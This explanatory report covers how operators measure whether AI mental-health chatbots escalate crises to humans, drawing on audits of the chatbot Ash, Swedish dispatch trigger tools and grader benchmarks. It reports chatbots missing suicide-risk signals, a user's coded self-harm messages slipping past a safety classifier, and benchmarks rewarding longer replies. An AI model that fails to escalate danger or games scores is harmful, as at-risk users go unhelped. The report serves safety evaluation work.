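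A user's report can contradict the experts' judgment. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company where most of them work. Ash gave no crisis number to one user who had wanted to cut themselves, but the user afterwards left feedback that the urge had gone. The auditors counted the conversation as a failure. Both judgments are reasonable, since the conversation may have helped and the user may still have needed a number for next time.

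### Conversations that nobody escalated

An operator that reviews only its escalations can count false alarms but not misses. The Swedish registry study by Torlén Wennlund and colleagues had a similar gap because it covered only calls that led to an ambulance.

Reading a random sample of the conversations that were not escalated reveals little about missed cases when true cases are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 needs escalation, and reviewers read 3,000 unescalated conversations without finding a miss. If a share *m* of unescalated conversations are misses, the chance of finding none is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. But true cases make up only 0.1% of all conversations, so a system that never escalated anything would still pass this test about one time in 20.

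The sample must contain enough true cases, meaning conversations that needed escalation. To show with 95% confidence that a system catches at least 95% of them, reviewers need 59 true cases and no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If one conversation in 1,000 is a true case, they would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen conversations, which would take nearly 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

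The Ash audit included a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians reviewed blind. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures occur in at most 0.50% of all conversations, but only 1% of conversations involved any risk. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% among such conversations.

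### Oversampling the suspicious ones

Reviewers can find more missed escalations for the same effort by focusing on conversations that look suspicious. In a hypothetical example, a second model flags suspicious conversations among 100,000 that were not escalated, and reviewers read a quarter of the flagged ones and one in 48 of the rest.

| Unescalated conversations | Total | Reviewed | Misses found | Conversations each one stands for | Estimated misses |
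|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Other | 96,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 10 | | 40 |

A purely random sample of 3,000 conversations would have turned up about one of those 40 misses instead of ten. But because the reviewers chose conversations that were likely to be bad, dividing 10 by 3,000 overstates the miss rate, at 0.33%. They have to weight each miss by the number of conversations it represents, which gives 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%.

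To calculate sensitivity, the operator also needs the number of true cases that the system did escalate. Suppose it escalated another 1,000 conversations, and reviewers judge that 60 of them needed it. The system then caught 60 of an estimated 100 true cases, or 60%. But a single miss among the 2,000 "other" conversations would have added 48 to the estimated total and cut the sensitivity to 41%. Even with none found, as many as 144 misses could remain in that group at the 95% confidence limit. The "other" conversations therefore need a decent share of the reviewers' time.

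The model that picks out suspicious conversations should differ from the one that decides on escalation, or both may overlook the same people. Ash's auditors used a separate language model, which read each conversation four times. In the September batch of 10,000, they followed up every conversation that it flagged at least once. In December, they required three flags. To check whether the stricter rule would miss failures, they looked at the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags and found no failures.

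Across both batches, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them, though this means only that a crisis number appeared on the screen. The paper reports the three failures as 0.38% of 800 flagged conversations, but many of those 800 involved no real risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the failure rate is 3.8%.

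Some cases will escape every filter. One Ash user explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and later messages that used only the code did not trigger the classifier. A reviewer who saw only the later conversation might also have missed the meaning.

### Working backwards from later events

Hospitals use another method, the trigger tool, which starts from events that often follow a mistake. Spangler, Edmark and colleagues (2020), in *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses*, applied it to 1,089 adults whom nurses in two Swedish regions had referred to non-emergency care. The trigger was an emergency department visit within seven days, and 258 patients (24%) made one. Two senior nurses read the hospital records and passed 80 doubtful cases to a group that included the medical directors of both dispatch centres, who could also listen to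 the calls.

The group found six avoidable harms, cases in which a prompt ambulance could have helped but the nurse had not asked enough to discover the need for one. One error, which delayed a patient's antibiotics, may have contributed to permanent harm. Two may have prolonged a hospital stay, two caused temporary harm, and the group finally rated the sixth as only a potential harm. No one had filed an incident report about any of the six. An operator that learns of its mistakes only through complaints should expect similar errors to go unreported.

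In all six cases, the nurses' software would have sent an ambulance, but three nurses had overridden it and three had not used it. The three cases of non-use are weak evidence that not using the software is risky, because nurses had not used it for 30% of all patients in the study, and six cases are too few to show a higher rate. Using the software was also not clearly associated with fewer emergency visits.

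All six patients were admitted to hospital. Spangler and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing only admissions within three days of the call, which would cut the number of records to read by a factor of more than ten. They derived this rule from the same six cases, and one of those patients arrived after 73 hours, so it needs testing on new data. The method also depends on linking calls to hospital records. The identity number this requires was missing or invalid for 30% of patients referred to non-emergency care, compared with 9% of all patients, partly because people with reduced consciousness could not give one.

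Deaths can also serve as triggers, as they did in the Danish audit. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, cites Italian research on patients who died after operators first coded them as non-urgent. The calls tended to be short, and the operators had collected too little vital information. Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) have since developed a national trigger tool for Swedish ambulance care, described in *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*.

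An assistant's operator rarely has users' hospital records, but it can check their later conversations. Useful triggers might include a complaint, a user's mention of a recent hospital stay, or an escalation within a few days of a conversation that ended without one. The last trigger would have exposed two of Ash's three failures, since both users got crisis resources in a later conversation. An operator can't calculate a miss rate from triggers, because people who die or stop using the assistant have no later conversations. Triggers are best for finding mistakes to learn from, alongside a weighted sample to estimate how common those mistakes are.

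### Was it warranted, and did it happen?

Reviewing enough conversations by hand is expensive, so operators will want to automate part of it. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a written policy into a small program that uses a cheap language model to answer narrow questions. Their escalation policy, taken from customer support, calls for a human once a user has raised the same unresolved request three times. The model reads the whole conversation to judge whether that has happened, and only the assistant's last reply to judge whether it connects the user to a human. Ordinary code then compares the two answers.

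Splitting the question this way sorts conversations into the same four groups as a dispatch table, which keeps misses separate from false alarms. It also improved accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano judged 56% of test conversations correctly with a single combined instruction and 82% with the program, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 69% to 95%. Another method, which let the models reason in intermediate steps, did slightly better with two of the three models tested, so SCOPE isn't the only way to get this gain.

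Deciding whether escalation is warranted is the harder part of judging an escalation system. In one example, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never arrived, and the second time adds that the tracking page now shows someone signed for it. Under the policy, a message with new information doesn't count as a repetition, so no escalation was due. An early version of the program counted it anyway. Crises have no such clear rule, and even clinicians may disagree about whether to escalate.

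The 286 test conversations were split almost evenly among the four outcomes, which is sensible for a test but unlike real traffic. If an assistant handles 98% of conversations correctly, a checker that is right 95% of the time will raise more false alarms than true ones, so a person still has to review what it flags. SCOPE also examines only the final reply, so it can't detect escalations that came too late.

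### Simulated users and automated graders

Developers can test a model with benchmarks that simulate crises before real users talk to it. Four studies from 2026 use language models as graders and compare their grades with clinicians' judgments.

Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH, in which one model plays a person at some level of suicide risk and another model talks to that person. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used 718 conversations in *DistressBench*, with user messages that clinicians had written in advance. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) collected 27 clinicians' ratings of single turns. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 13- to 17-year-olds talking with 18 chatbots in *SAFE-Teen*.

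| Benchmark | Measure | Clinicians with each other | Grader with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DistressBench | Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| *A clinically validated framework* | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| SAFE-Teen | Krippendorff's alpha | | 0.66 |

The rows use different measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks. In each of the first three rows, the grader agrees with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agree with each other, but this doesn't make it the better judge. Pooling judgments evens out individual quirks, and VERA-MH compares its grader with a consensus of three clinicians, while DistressBench's grader is itself a majority of three models. SAFE-Teen's grader matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of judgments. The lower figure of 0.66 corrects for chance and covers only the criteria that applied.

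Good overall agreement can also hide misses. VERA-MH's graders caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated potentially very harmful. These studies also can't easily show when an assistant should have acted. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses a grader to classify every chatbot turn as recognising or missing the risk. But when Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn, agreement among the clinicians was about 0.03, barely above chance, and the team withdrew that analysis.

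The benchmarks have found weaknesses. In DistressBench, models that fully recognised a crisis still omitted at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of conversations. Of 200 such cases examined more closely, 94.5% did offer some route to human help, so the usual fault was incomplete advice. An average can also hide a specific weakness. In SAFE-Teen, a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety cut overall failures from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

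Scores may also reward the wrong habits. Longer replies scored higher in DistressBench, and adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh place. But one clear instruction may help a frightened user more than a long reply. Every DistressBench conversation involves suicide or self-harm, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model escalates harmless conversations, such as one about a novelist's plot. A test set for escalation needs many harmless conversations that look dangerous.

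Simulated users are a further weak point, as they were in PersonaChatBench. Clinicians found VERA-MH's users mostly realistic as people with mental-health concerns, but found their writing less realistic. The users were as open about suicidal thoughts as instructed in only 36.5% of ratings, which matters because at-risk users who are guarded are the hardest to detect. SAFE-Teen copies a conversation at the point where the chatbot offers help, then has the teenager accept in one copy and decline in the other. This isolates the effect of the user's reaction, but it only works if the chatbot offers help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses fixed scripts instead. To check the grader, a human coder codes replies without seeing the grader's codes or knowing which chatbot replied.

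### What an operator should publish

A useful report could be short, but it would need at least these figures, with dates and model versions, because operators change their systems every few months.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Missed cases | Share of estimated true cases not escalated, with the sampling method and a 95% interval |
| False alarms | Share of escalations that proved unnecessary, and share of harmless conversations escalated |
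| Topic and language | Both error rates for each, with the number of true cases behind them |
| Time to a human | Median, slowest 5%, and share of users who left before anyone answered |
| After the handoff | How often a named person accepted the case, what they decided, and whether the user got help |
| User experience | Whether users understood what was happening and could act on it, with the response rate |

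As in dispatch, the choice of denominator can make a system look safer than it is. The operator in the invented example could truthfully report that its system misses a person who needs help in 0.04% of conversations and wrongly escalates fewer than 1%, even though it misses 40% of the people who need help and 94% of its escalations are unnecessary.

Results for less common languages will be based on few cases. If the system catches all ten true cases in one language, reviewers can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity in that language is above 74%. They can sample those languages more heavily and reweight the totals as before. Benchmarks like DistressBench, which is in English and assumes American crisis services, won't make up for the shortage of cases.

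Measured waiting times depend on when the clock starts. If it starts when the detector fires, the measured wait can be short even when the system took 20 messages to detect an overdose. Clinicians may disagree about which message should have raised concern, so a practical place to start the clock is the first message that contains one of the clear danger signs on the operator's list.

### A trial in stages

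An operator can begin by running the new detector silently on live conversations, recording what it would have done while the existing safeguards stay in place. This shows the operator how many alarms to expect and how many staff it would need to handle them. Reviewers should look at the most serious cases immediately, because an operator that learns of an overdose can't leave it for later analysis.

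The next step is limited live use, perhaps for one topic and one language while trained staff are on duty. The staff check every escalation, and the operator decides in advance what would stop the trial, such as waits above a set limit.

A randomised comparison makes sense only then. Both dispatch trials of advisory software withheld only the AI's advice, never the usual care, and the same limit should apply here. An operator shouldn't withhold escalation from someone in evident danger, or remove an existing safeguard to create a control group. It can randomise where informed people are unsure which option is better, for example between a hotline number and an offered live transfer, or between two thresholds for borderline messages. Someone in crisis can't properly consent to an experiment, so the operator should tell users about the trial beforehand and let an independent board stop it.

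Randomising individual users would bias the comparison if both groups share a queue. A lower escalation threshold sends more people to the counsellors, which makes users in the other group wait longer too. Assigning whole shifts to one threshold or the other avoids most of this bias but requires more data.

Even a large operator will be unable to answer some questions. Suppose that 20% of users in danger reach a counsellor under the old system and 30% under the new one. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 true cases in each group, which means about 580,000 conversations in total if one in 1,000 is a true case. If the trial instead measures serious harm, and the new system halves the rate from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300 true cases in each group, or 4.6 million conversations. The operator would also need a way to learn what happened to every person in those cases.
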